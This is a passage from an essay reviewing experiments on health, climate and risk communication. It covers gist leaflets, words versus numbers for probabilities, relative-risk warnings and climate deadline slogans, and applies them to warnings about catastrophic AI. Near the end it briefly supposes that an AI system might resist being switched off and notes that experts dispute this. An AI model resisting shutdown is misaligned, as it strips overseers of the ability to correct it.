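The researchers' preferred explanation is that the leaflet gave people more to read. NHS standards for informed choice required them to send the full booklet too, so people who found its 16 pages daunting received a leaflet as well. In the postal trial, 79.7% of people with both documents said they had read everything, compared with 83.9% of people with only the booklet. That difference could be due to chance, though it is in the expected direction. Only a trial of the leaflet on its own could settle the question, and the researchers recommend one.

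People may also have already known enough. In the postal trial, more than 90% of the booklet group passed the knowledge test without the leaflet. This explains the national result less convincingly, because the people who answered the questionnaire were more affluent than those who did not. The national trial did not measure knowledge, so nobody knows whether the leaflet taught its much wider audience anything.

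The last three rows of the table suggest habit as a simpler explanation. About 85% of the people in the trial had received an earlier invitation, and most of them did what they had done before. The largest difference, 1.4 points, was among people invited for the first time, who had no habit to follow. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a new leaflet is most likely to influence people who have not yet made up their minds.

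Knowing about a test is also different from taking it. At the time of the trials, the kit required two samples from each of three bowel movements, and a clearer leaflet did not make this less unpleasant. Wardle and colleagues suggest that the leaflets may have affected people's intentions but not their actions. The postal trial of the gist leaflet does not fit this explanation. Knowledge rose a little in that trial but intentions did not change significantly, so the leaflet seems to have failed before the step from intention to action.

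Uptake is a poor measure of whether people understood. The researchers kept persuasion out of the leaflet because the NHS wants people to make an informed choice. Someone who learns that the test can miss cancer, and that an abnormal result is often a false alarm, might reasonably decline it. If the leaflet had led one person to take the test and another to refuse it, both for good reasons, uptake would not have changed. Similarly, people may learn something from a campaign about AI even if it doesn't change support for a ban.

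### A computer tutor and a misinformation detector

BRCA Gist is a computer tutor for women who are considering a genetic test for breast-cancer risk. Christopher Wolfe, Reyna and their colleagues based its design on fuzzy-trace theory. In their report on the postal trial, Smith and colleagues cite a randomised trial of the tutor as evidence that the approach improves comprehension. *Educating Intuition*, an overview of the theory's applications, also lists genetic testing among its experimental successes. A tutor can spend far longer on an explanation than a leaflet can, so this evidence is more comparable to that from the sex-education course. The decision also differs from the one about bowel screening, which the health service offers to everyone in an age group. Many women have no particular reason to take a genetic test, so using an effective tutor should lead some of them to decide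 against it.

*Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (Gleaves and Broniatowski, 2024) reports a more recent experiment with a much shorter explanation. The researchers asked 205 online workers to use Information Tracer, a tool that tracks how web links spread on social media. Each person judged whether one link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. All three links led to false stories about COVID-19, so participants had to interpret the tool's figures and could not find the answer by checking whether the story was true.

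All participants read a tutorial on how the tool calculates those figures. One of them, the "breakout" score, measures how many platforms a link has spread to. Some also read a section called "The Bottom Line", which explained that a high score might indicate a campaign, because spreading a link across more platforms exposes more people to manipulation. It added that most links score 1 or lower.

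On a seven-point scale, participants who had only the tutorial rated the clearly coordinated link about one point higher than the uncoordinated one. The gap was about two points for those who also had the explanation. The overall effect was small but significant, although the change for any single link was not significant.

The third link was ambiguous, with one suspicious figure and two ordinary ones. People in both groups rated it only about 0.15 points lower than the clearly coordinated link. The explanation therefore helped people tell "possibly" from "no", but not from "definitely". Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this, since it holds that people sort things into simple categories first. The result is also a warning for anyone who writes about catastrophic AI risk, because much of that argument is about whether a possible disaster is likely.

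The experiment has two weaknesses. Gleaves and Broniatowski could not measure how long people spent reading, and the group with the explanation had more to read. More importantly, they classified the links by comparing the tool's figures with typical values, and the explanation taught people to do much the same. The result shows that people use a number better when somebody tells them what it means, but not that they became better at detecting real campaigns.

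### What the successful messages had in common

In the cases where gist messages worked, even modestly, specialists could agree on the main point. The team that wrote the bowel leaflet consulted screening staff, the programme's directors and an epidemiologist about what it should convey, and nobody in a sex-education class disputes that HIV is a virus. Each message also came with an explanation. The effects were larger when the explanation was thorough, as in the sex-education course, but the trials differ in too many ways to prove that this was the reason.

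The researchers could also check the outcome. They knew whether an abnormal result always means cancer, and in the national trial they could count the returned kits. From that count, they found that a leaflet readers liked and understood had not raised uptake.

A message about AI catastrophe can meet some of these conditions. Its writers can explain a mechanism and test whether readers know what superintelligence is or wrongly believe that it already exists. But they cannot find a panel that would agree on how worried people should be, and they have no measure like the returned kit for judging whether readers decided well. The health trials therefore support short messages about AI mainly as a way to teach particular facts. Even for that purpose, the trials suggest modest gains from a leaflet and larger ones only from something closer to a course.

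## When does replacing numbers with words mislead?

Writers of short messages often save space by replacing a figure with a word such as "common" or "rare". Public health agencies did this with the side effects of COVID-19 vaccines, and Rosen, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Risk Communication Format and Perceived Risk of Adverse Events*, tested how people interpreted such descriptions. In January 2022 they recruited 939 American adults who were not fully vaccinated and boosted. They randomly assigned each person to read about the side effects in either words or figures, then asked them to estimate their own risk after the next dose.

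| Side effect described as "common" | Published rate | Average estimate, word only | Average estimate, figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 47% | 49.6% | 45.3% |
| Headache | 41% | 45.4% | 40.9% |
| Fever | 8% | 41.4% | 15.4% |

People who read that fever was a "common" side effect estimated their risk at about five times the published rate. The word distorted estimates for headache and fatigue much less, apparently by luck. Readers seem to take "common" to mean between 40% and 50%, and the true rates for those two side effects were in that range. Individual estimates still varied far more with the word than with the figure. For headache, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 28.9 points with the word and 17.2 with the figure, so many people were badly wrong even though the average was nearly right.

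The study also covered myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, which has a published rate of about 12 cases in a million. Half of those who read that it was "rare" put their risk at 2% or more. Among people who saw the figure, the median estimate was 0.001%, or 10 in a million.

Because the question was about personal risk, someone who had run a fever after an earlier dose had good reason to answer more than 8%. That may be why even people who had seen the figure gave higher answers. It cannot explain the 26-point gap between the groups, because people were randomly assigned to read one version or the other.

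"Common" was the right word for the fever under European Commission guidelines, which reserve it for side effects that affect between 1% and 10% of people. Readers who don't know that scale have to guess what the word means, and other details can sway their guesses. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, which reproduces the guidelines, Vromans, Pauws and colleagues (2020) asked 141 Dutch cancer patients and survivors to imagine choosing chemotherapy. Some of the risks applied to people in general and others to people of the reader's own sex and age with the same stage of cancer. When the message used only words, participants gave higher and less accurate estimates for the personalised risks than for the general ones. When it added a figure, such as "10 out of 100", the difference disappeared.

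### One word, many numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes numerical definitions of the words it uses for probabilities. "Very likely" means more than 90%, "likely" more than 66%, "unlikely" less than 33% and "very unlikely" less than 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words that way. They gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each sentence was intended to convey. This is a better test of a word than the vaccine question, because the volunteers were judging what the writer meant, not their own risk.

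A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. People who saw no numbers in the text gave "very unlikely" a median reading of 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Some of the "unlikely" sentences contained a double negative, which may have confused people, but the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word.

Some volunteers could open the panel's table of definitions whenever they liked, but this helped only slightly. Printing the range beside each word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helped more, reducing the share of estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%. The researchers later repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that 27% of people understood the words as the panel intended, and 40% did when the numbers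 were printed beside them.

Most readers were still wrong, even with the answer in front of them. David Budescu, who led the research, told SciDev.Net that some people's own views of climate change may have influenced their estimates. N. H. Ravindranath, an IPCC author, saw no reason to change the format, because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to it. But people who misread a word seldom realise it, so the lack of objections is weak evidence that the policymakers understood. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", in which everyone assumes that everyone else understands the word as they do.

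In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016), Budescu also proposes changing the definitions to suit readers. His team based new boundaries on how Americans use the words in daily life, then checked them against the answers of British and Australian readers. About 40% of those answers fitted the new definitions, compared with 26% for the panel's own. This gain came from changing the definitions, without improving readers' understanding of the sentences. A "very likely" with a lower threshold would also commit the panel to less.

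In all 25 samples of the international study, readers tended to take the words to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. If the pattern holds for AI, a sceptic who calls human extinction "very unlikely", meaning one chance in 100, could leave readers thinking the chance is closer to one in three.

### Twice the risk of what?

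Some numbers are no more informative than words. In October 1995 the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the British government, warned that the newest type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of blood clots in the veins. Officials sent 190,000 letters to doctors, pharmacists and health directors, and the media covered the story heavily. Both "doubled" and "increased by 100%" describe relative risk, which compares one group's risk with another's without giving the size of either.

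The government knew how large they were. According to Hansard (1996), the record of debates and answers in Parliament, officials had estimates by 13 October, five days before they posted the letters. They expected about 15 cases a year per 100,000 women on an older pill and about 30 per 100,000 on the newer ones. The ratio and the difference give very different impressions:

30 ÷ 15 = 2, but 30 − 15 = 15 extra cases per 100,000 women, or 0.015%.

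A rise from 15,000 to 30,000 cases would also be a doubling. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer point out in *Risk Communication* that a writer could make the same change look trivial. Switching back to the older pills would cut clots by 50%, but would raise the number of women without a clot by only 0.015%.

Many women stopped taking the pill. Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, compared conceptions just before and just after the announcement. They estimated that it raised conceptions by more than 7% and abortions by more than 9% over the next five months, mostly among women under 25 and poorer women. Gigerenzer (2009), in *Making sense of health statistics*, cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales in the following year. By comparison, a minister told Parliament that following the committee's advice would prevent about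 two deaths and 100 to 150 clots a year (Hansard, 1995).

Pregnancy also causes clots. The European medicines regulator (EMEA) put the rate at 60 per 100,000 pregnancies in *Combined oral contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2001). A woman who stopped taking the newer pill for fear of clots and then became pregnant therefore about doubled her risk, from about 30 in 100,000.

The regulator's review found that the newer pills raised the risk by a factor of between 1.5 and 2 compared with the older ones, and that no woman needed to stop taking her pill because of it. Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved the studies behind the warning, but the review came after the study they cite. The warning was therefore roughly true, and it misled people because it left out the baseline risk.

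Gigerenzer's confident claim that the absolute figures would have prevented the panic is plausible but untested, because nobody tried a version of the warning that included them. Del Bono and colleagues measured the effect of the whole episode, including the rushed announcement. Broadcasters began calling at nine in the morning on 19 October, and officials brought the announcement forward to noon, which left doctors less time to read their letters before patients heard the news.

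The same omission occurred in 2002, when American researchers announced that hormone therapy after the menopause raised the risk of heart disease and breast cancer. *Are you understanding what I am saying?* describes the relative risks reported to the public as accurate but misleading, because they came without the absolute risks, which were small.

### A clear probability of an unclear event

Readers can also mistake which outcome a probability refers to. Many took "at increased risk" from COVID-19 to mean a greater chance of catching the virus. *Ambiguity and Unintended Inferences About Risk Messages for COVID-19* also tested a clearer wording, "at increased risk of developing severe symptoms".

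The new wording made little difference for COVID-19. In February 2021, 53% of people who read the original message thought it was about infection, compared with 46% of those who read the clearer one, a gap that could be due to chance. The researchers also told people that men were at increased risk from Xora, a virus they had invented. For Xora, the clearer wording cut the misreading from 74% to 19%. People who read the vague message also thought men were considerably more likely than women to catch Xora, but this gap was small among those who read the clearer one.

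The researchers suspect that a year of vague messages about COVID-19 had fixed the wrong meaning in people's minds. The two experiments differed in other ways, such as which group was at risk, so they don't prove this. If the researchers are right, campaigners would find it easier to define a new term well than to correct the meaning of one already in use, such as "AI risk".

Adding a number would not have helped, because a number can leave it just as unclear what event is meant. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30% to 50% risk of sexual problems. Many patients thought they would have problems in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters. The psychiatrist meant that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients would have a problem, and patients who were told this were much less afraid. Similarly, some people think a 30% chance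 of rain means rain over 30% of the area, and others think it means rain 30% of the time.

People also interpret probability words differently when the event is vague. Budescu and colleagues found that people read "likely" as a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a specific rise in sea level. They recommend defining the event first and giving it a probability only when the definition is clear. Few people who state a probability of "doom" from AI define "doom" when they give the number.

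### Is "serious possibility" precise enough?

Fuzzy-trace theorists defend phrases such as "serious possibility" because a figure alone does not convey its meaning. Sometimes there is also no precise probability to report. An analyst judging whether a foreign government is building a weapon cannot count how often governments have done so in identical circumstances, so an answer of "37%" would imply more precision than the evidence supports.

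Researchers who favour numbers accept part of the case for words. Budescu and colleagues say a message should be as precise as the evidence behind it, and they note that the IPCC chose words partly because scientists' estimates vary. Rosen and colleagues concede that a figure may convey unwarranted certainty.

Replacing a number with a phrase can mislead when the phrase is much vaguer than the evidence. Budescu and colleagues doubt that the scientists who wrote "very likely" about the warmth of the late twentieth century meant a probability below 70%, yet a quarter of readers interpreted it that way. Those readers faced uncertainty about what the phrase meant as well as the scientists' uncertainty about the climate.

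A range of numbers also avoids false precision, with less risk of being misread than words. When Budescu and colleagues printed narrower ranges beside the words, readers' own ranges narrowed as well, from 23 points to 11 for "very likely". People evidently notice how wide a range is, so a writer can use the width to show how much is unknown. If experts' estimates run from 5% to 40%, "between 5% and 40%" is no more precise than the evidence, and it is much harder to misread than "a serious possibility".

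Fuzzy-trace theorists could object that these experiments measured estimates, and that people might act the same way whether they believed 41% or 15%. The objection is fair for the vaccine and climate studies, since neither tested a decision. But the size of the estimate seems to have mattered in earlier work that Rosen and colleagues cite, where the inflated estimates that words produce made patients less willing to start a medicine or join a clinical trial.

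The phrase "a serious possibility" can mislead even in intelligence work, where precise probabilities are scarcest. In the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, it would have described both the CIA's view that the tubes were probably for centrifuges and the Department of Energy's view that they probably were not, hiding the disagreement from anyone who had to act on the intelligence.

Still, the phrase is sometimes all that a decision requires. Imagine a town council that is considering a flood barrier. A flood would do £10 million of damage, and the barrier would prevent all of it. If the council cares only about the average cost, the barrier is worth buying when

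probability of a flood × £10 million > price of the barrier.

The council should buy a £100,000 flood barrier if the chance of a flood over the barrier's lifetime is above 1%. Suppose the town's hydrologists disagree, with estimates from 5% to 40%. Every estimate is above the threshold, so the council can make the right decision knowing only that "a flood is a serious possibility". If the barrier costs £2 million, the threshold rises to 20%, and the right decision depends on which hydrologist is right. Councillors who see the range can tell that they need to find this out, while councillors who hear only the phrase could vote without realising it.

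Words are enough when a decision depends on which category a risk falls into and every reasonable estimate puts it in the same one. When the decision depends on the size of the risk, readers need numbers. That is why "doubled risk" was such a poor guide to the pill. Women had to compare the danger of one pill with that of another pill or a pregnancy, any of which could cause a clot. Writers therefore need to know what the reader has to decide before choosing between a word and a number.

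When a number is necessary, it works best next to a word and a clearly defined event. The word gives readers an initial interpretation, and the number limits how far that interpretation can be from what the writer meant.

With AI, the same reader may face both kinds of decision. A reader deciding whether governments should fund any research into catastrophic AI risk is like the council with the cheap barrier, and may need to know only that informed people take the possibility seriously. A reader deciding whether to support a ban on superintelligence, which would delay any cures superintelligence might bring, may need to know whether the danger is closer to 1% or to 50%, and "a serious possibility" could mean either.

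## What do short climate messages teach, and what do they get wrong?

Climate change is the nearest precedent for public warnings about AI. It is a global danger whose worst effects lie in the future, and few people can check the science themselves. Campaigners have tried to convey it with statistics, short explanations, deadlines and fear. Experiments on all four suggest that a short message can correct a specific belief quite well, but that people who learn the fact often still want much the same policies.

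### The 97% message

A consensus message is a short statement of how many experts agree on a point. The best known is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Advocates of these messages expect people who learn that scientists agree to become more certain that climate change is real, then more worried about it, and then more willing to support action.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, focused on the first stage. They asked 2,167 American online workers what share of climate scientists agree, showed them one or more messages, and asked again. One message was a pie chart of the 97% figure. Another was a real petition whose organisers claim that over 31,000 American scientists see no evidence that greenhouse gases will cause catastrophic heating.

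| What people saw | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word puzzle | 72.2% | 72.5% | +0.4 |
| Pie chart | 70.6% | 90.3% | +19.7 |
| Petition | 72.0% | 63.1% | −9.0 |
| Pie chart, then petition | 73.5% | 73.0% | −0.5 |
| Pie chart, short warning, then petition | 73.3% | 79.8% | +6.5 |
| Pie chart, long warning, then petition | 71.2% | 83.9% | +12.7 |

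The pie chart alone brought the average to within seven points of the right answer, and the petition wiped out the whole gain. The short warning preserved a third of the gain. It said that some politically motivated groups try to make scientists seem divided, and repeated that they are not. The long warning, which preserved two-thirds, added that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science, and that the names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. But the long warning rebutted the petition people were about to read, so the result doesn't show that it would protect them against a different one.

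The researchers describe the pattern as strikingly similar across political parties, but their figures contain an exception. Republicans who saw the pie chart and then the petition ended up eight points below where they had started, almost as if they had never seen the chart. Each group included only about 65 Republicans, so the evidence for this exception is weak.

A warning can also describe a misleading technique without mentioning the message that uses it. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) told some of their 714 American participants how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public. Participants then read a news article that presented climate scientists and contrarians as evenly matched. Those who read only the article estimated scientific agreement at 63.5%, compared with 68.9% in a control group. Those who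 first read about the tobacco industry estimated it at 70.0%, so the warning protected them from the article but did not teach them the true figure.

People who read about the 97% consensus before reading the article estimated agreement at 86.1%, so here misinformation did not cancel the message. One likely reason is that the article only implied that scientists disagree, whereas the petition was a direct denial. Cook and colleagues also described several studies behind the figure, which may have made it harder to dismiss than a single chart. Support for climate policy differed much less, averaging 3.70 in this group and 3.50 among people who read the article alone.

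The largest test of the later stages took place in 2023. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people and showed some of them the 97% message, while a control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing twice a day. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers usually vary). It raised belief that climate change is happening by 0.06, belief that humans are the main cause by 0.10, and worry by about 0.05. The effect on support for public action was 0.02, and the analysis slightly favoured no effect.

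The later effects are small. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the message has a 63% chance of giving a higher estimate of agreement than a random person who did not, but only a 51% chance of being more worried.

About two-thirds of the participants had degrees. Before seeing a message, participants estimated scientific agreement at about 85% on average, so most had little left to learn. People who leaned right or distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more, because they started further from the truth. The researchers also measured support with one general question, minutes after one message. Even so, the pattern matches earlier, mostly American research. Većkalov and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which short messages had no effect on support for public action.

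The researchers also tested a stronger version, which added that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis. It did not increase worry or support any further. People already had a fairly accurate idea of this figure, and the researchers suspect that 88% may also be too low to persuade, because even a little dissent among experts can weaken a consensus message. The wording was also imprecise, because the figure came from a survey of authors for the IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, rather than climate scientists in general.

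### Explaining the greenhouse effect

People can learn from the 97% figure that climate scientists agree humans are causing global warming, but not why they agree. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark (2016) surveyed 270 park visitors and community-college students in California and found that hardly any could explain how global warming works. Only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat, and nobody correctly described how the gases absorb light, yet 80% accepted that the world is warming.

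Ranney and Clark's shortest explanation of global warming takes 35 words. The Earth absorbs visible light from the sun and gives off the energy as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared light, so this energy escapes slowly. When people add more of these gases, the energy escapes even more slowly, and the Earth gets warmer.

This is a mechanism explanation, a brief account of how a harm comes about. Ranney and Clark expanded it to 400 words, which people read in under two minutes. Among 80 Berkeley students, average scores on a test of the mechanism rose from 3.8 to 6.5 out of nine, and were still 6.3 about four days later. Their acceptance of global warming rose much less, from 6.20 to 6.54 on a nine-point scale, and had slipped to 6.44 by the later test. Among 38 online workers, who knew less to begin with, test scores rose from 1.9 to 4.8 and then fell to 3.9, while acceptance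 rose from 6.3 to 6.6 and stayed there.

As with the consensus message, people learned the fact itself well and changed their wider beliefs a little. But Ranney and Clark expect knowledge of a mechanism to move an argument forward when an appeal to authority cannot. When two people cite rival experts, the argument stalls. If one can explain how greenhouse gases slow the escape of energy, the other has to say why adding more of them would make no difference.

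Numbers seem to help people retain the explanation. In another experiment, 63 high-school students had three 15-minute lessons on the mechanism. Half also estimated six key climate statistics and then learned the true values, while the others did the same with unrelated figures. Five weeks later, the students who had learned the climate statistics retained at least twice as much of what they had gained about the mechanism as the other students did.

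Statistics alone can raise or lower people's acceptance of global warming. Seven well-chosen facts raised acceptance among another 38 online workers from 6.4 to 6.8, but also left them feeling less knowledgeable. In a further experiment, Ranney and Clark lowered students' acceptance by showing them misleading statistics of the kind that campaigners against climate action use, such as the slight cooling of the Earth between 1940 and 1975. That cooling happened, but it doesn't show the trend over more than a century, so an accurate message can still mislead people.

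These experiments were small, and most compared the same people before and after reading. Ranney and Clark found no sign that conservatives reacted against the explanation, but 38 people are too few to rule it out. The German studies they cite as replications mainly reproduced the link between knowing the mechanism and accepting global warming, which is weaker evidence than reproducing the gain itself. That link held immediately after teaching and a month later.

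The experiments also don't show whether an explanation changes what people want governments to do. In the Californian survey, people who understood more were more willing to make some personal sacrifices, but they may have read up on the subject because they already cared.

### The ozone confusion

In the same survey, 74% of people wrongly named the loss of the ozone layer as a major cause of global warming. Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Chemicals once common in spray cans and refrigerators destroyed some of this ozone, which lets in more ultraviolet light but is not why the world is warming.

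It is easy to confuse global warming with the hole in the ozone layer, because "we made a hole in the sky and the heat is getting in" is simpler than the true explanation. That story also leads people to conclude correctly that the world is warming, that humans are responsible and that this is bad, but it leads them to the wrong remedy. When Ann Bostrom, Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and Daniel Read interviewed Americans for a study published in 1994, people often confused the two problems and named spray cans among the causes of warming. Most of the solutions they proposed were general pollution controls, which they rarely linked to carbon dioxide or energy use.

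A related survey of educated adults in Pittsburgh in 1992 found the same confusion. When researchers repeated it in 2009, people rarely mentioned ozone and were much more likely to name energy use. The California survey asked different questions, which may explain the apparent conflict with its 74%. Ranney and Clark got that figure when they asked about a list of possible causes, but only 16% of people blamed damage to the atmosphere, such as ozone loss, in their own explanations. People may keep believing a wrong idea long after they stop bringing it up themselves.

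Phasing out the chemicals that destroy ozone has slowed warming, because they are also greenhouse gases. But someone who thinks the ozone hole causes climate change, and hears that the hole is healing, could reasonably conclude that the climate is recovering too. The consensus message would not correct this mistake, because someone who believes this already agrees that humans are responsible. A survey of how worried people are would not detect it either. The bus driver who read a poster about superintelligence and wanted the chatbot removed from his timetable page made much the same mistake.

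### How a range became "12 years left"

The IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5°C* (October 2018) estimated that warming had reached about 1°C and was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace the slogan "12 years" to that range, which runs from 12 to 34 years after 2018. The Guardian's headline, "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN", gave only the early end of the range and mentioned a catastrophe instead of 1.5°C of warming.

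Chestney and Chung (2018) reported for Reuters that 2030 was also a date for cutting emissions. Keeping warming to 1.5°C would require emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by then, and to reach net zero by mid-century. So "12 years" could mean the time until the world might pass a certain temperature, or the time in which to cut emissions by nearly half. The second meaning is closer to something a government could act on, but it depends on choosing 1.5°C as the goal.

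Myles Allen, one of the report's authors, objected to the slogan. Allen (2019), in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*, complains that it is unclear whether chaos will arrive after 12 years or whether people have 12 years to prevent it, and that both versions are misleading. "Please stop saying something globally bad is going to happen in 2030," he wrote. Harm had already begun, and every further half degree would matter. He put the rate of warming at a little over 0.2°C a decade, which gives

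(1.5°C − 1.0°C) ÷ 0.2°C per decade = 2.5 decades,

or slightly less. On that estimate the world would pass 1.5°C in the early 2040s, near the middle of the report's range and about a decade after the slogan's date.

Asayama and colleagues accept that a deadline conveys urgency better than a temperature or a tonnage of carbon dioxide. More recent research supports them. King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) describes experiments in which people found a threat more urgent when it was due "within 20 years" than when it was due "by 2046". But a countdown, unlike a calendar year, becomes inaccurate as time passes. Anyone who repeats "12 years left" in 2026 overstates the time until 2030 by eight years.

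They object that a deadline suggests disaster will strike suddenly once it passes, when the effects of climate change are more likely to be gradual and intermittent. They also expect governments to look for ways to extend the deadline. A government could count a temporary rise above 1.5°C as success if temperatures later came back down, or reflect sunlight away from the Earth to hold the temperature steady without cutting emissions. Talk of an emergency could serve as an excuse for authoritarian rule. People who are not already concerned may find the message alarmist. And if 2030 passes without an obvious disaster, the public may decide that scientists raised a false alarm.

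Other critics feared that a deadline would make people despair. According to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse tested this by randomly assigning more than 1,000 people to read an article with a deadline, an article that rejected the deadline, or nothing. Compared with people who read nothing, those who read the deadline article saw climate change as more severe and were more supportive of making it a government priority. Contrary to the critics' fear, they also felt more able to do something about it. People who read the article rejecting the deadline felt more able to act as well, but their political support did not clearly rise.

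This is good evidence against the fear that deadlines cause immediate despair, but weaker evidence in favor of using them. The comparison group read nothing, so some of the effect could come from reading any serious climate article. Wanting the government to treat a problem as a priority is also easier than accepting the cost of a solution. Scimex's *The urgency of the climate crisis is not convincing us* reports on a study in the journal One Earth that found stressing urgency was not enough to raise support for climate policies.

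A single-session study can't test the cry-wolf argument, because the argument depends on what people think after a deadline has passed. At least one such deadline has passed. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in Nature that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) revisited the essay when that deadline arrived and discussed what campaigners should do next. This episode is an example of the problem, but without surveys from before and after the deadline, it can't show that anyone's trust fell.

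Most people may not remember the dates well enough to feel let down. In its 2022 report, the IPCC said that emissions had to peak by 2025 to keep the 1.5°C limit realistic. The Tyndall Centre's *MPs and public overestimate time left for climate action study finds* describes a survey in which 100 British Members of Parliament chose the date from a list from 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps. Fewer than 15% got it right, compared with the roughly 17% expected from random guessing among the six dates. More than 7,200 members of the public in four countries did similarly badly. About 30% of the MPs chose 2030, possibly because they had heard most about that deadline, though they weren't asked why.

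### One frightening text, several effects

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a deliberately gloomy text with pictures and the claim that readers who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

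The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a post, and effort. They measured effort by letting people plant up to eight real trees, each of which required a tedious search through a page of 60 numbers.

The gloomy text raised willingness to share a post by 12.1%, more than any other method. The post was a tip about eating less meat and dairy, so this does not show that frightening posts spread further. By comparison, the best method for changing beliefs, which made climate change feel closer to home, added only 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. People who had read the gloomy text also planted fewer trees than the control group.

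The gloomy text's effect on support for climate policies depended on how strongly people already believed in climate change. It reduced support among those who began with low to moderate belief, who are the people a campaign most needs to persuade. Sharing was the text's best result, so a campaigner who counted only shares would have missed this drop in support.

The fall in tree planting may reflect impatience rather than paralysing fear. The methods that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest, and people who had already spent several minutes on a survey may have been less willing to search for numbers. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the 11 methods increased planting. These included a message that 99% of climate scientists agree, but not the gloomy text. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that some readers may also have felt that a few trees were pointless against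 so large a threat, but they did not test this.

The method that raised policy support most, by 2.6 points, was emotional without being bleak. It had people write a letter to a child who would read it as an adult. Reading such a letter may do less than writing one. In an experiment with 1,654 American parents, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed some of them an AI-generated letter written as if from the future, in one version by their own child. The letters made parents more concerned about future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity.

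Experts are not good at predicting these results. In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted how each method would affect Americans. The academics' predictions were more accurate for beliefs and policy support, but neither group accurately predicted the effect on tree planting.

### How AI differs as a subject for messages

By 2018 scientists had measured about 1°C of warming, so even a careless slogan about 12 years was based on a measurement, and Allen could correct it with simple division. Nobody can check a predicted date for an AI catastrophe this way. Researchers can track what AI systems are able to do, but they have no agreed level of ability at which people would lose control, and no earlier catastrophes to count. Any date, even an expert's, is therefore a judgement. If it passes without a catastrophe, campaigners will have no equivalent of the temperature record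 to show that the danger was growing.

The greenhouse effect is also settled physics, so Ranney and Clark can expect an explanation of it to end an argument. With AI, informed people dispute steps in the mechanism. If someone explains how a system might resist being switched off, Richards and colleagues can reply that it would need a great deal before it could do without people. A short explanation can teach readers what each side thinks would happen, but not which side is right.

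The largest difference between climate change and AI risk is how much experts agree. When a newspaper presents climate scientists as evenly divided over whether humans are causing warming, it misleads its readers, and warning people about this tactic protects a true belief. AI experts are divided about catastrophe, so a similar warning would teach people something false, and an article that presents both sides may be accurate. An honest consensus message about AI would have to make a narrower claim that nearly all experts accept. Većkalov and colleagues' findings on the 88% figure suggest that a mere majority, even correctly reported, might not persuade many people.

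## What happens when caveats and uncertainty are left out?

Writers of short messages often cut caveats first. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) cites research in which journalists regularly ignored scientific uncertainty, and doctors avoided mentioning it for fear of confusing patients. Many communicators also expect audiences to mistake doubt for incompetence. Other researchers worry instead that people who read something easy will think they know enough to judge it. Both fears have some basis, but speakers lose little trust by stating how uncertain a figure is, and usually lose more when experts disagree.

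### Easy texts and confident readers

Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues at the University of Münster gave 73 German adults a booklet in which an imaginary friend asked about health claims, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. A real article followed each question. Two of the four articles came from publications for experts and two from the popular press (Fradera, 2017, *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*). People agreed more with the claims in the popular articles, felt more confident that they understood the issue, and were less likely to say they needed an expert. The researchers' explanation is that readers feel they already have "a fairly complete picture of the issue" (Times Higher Education, *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*).

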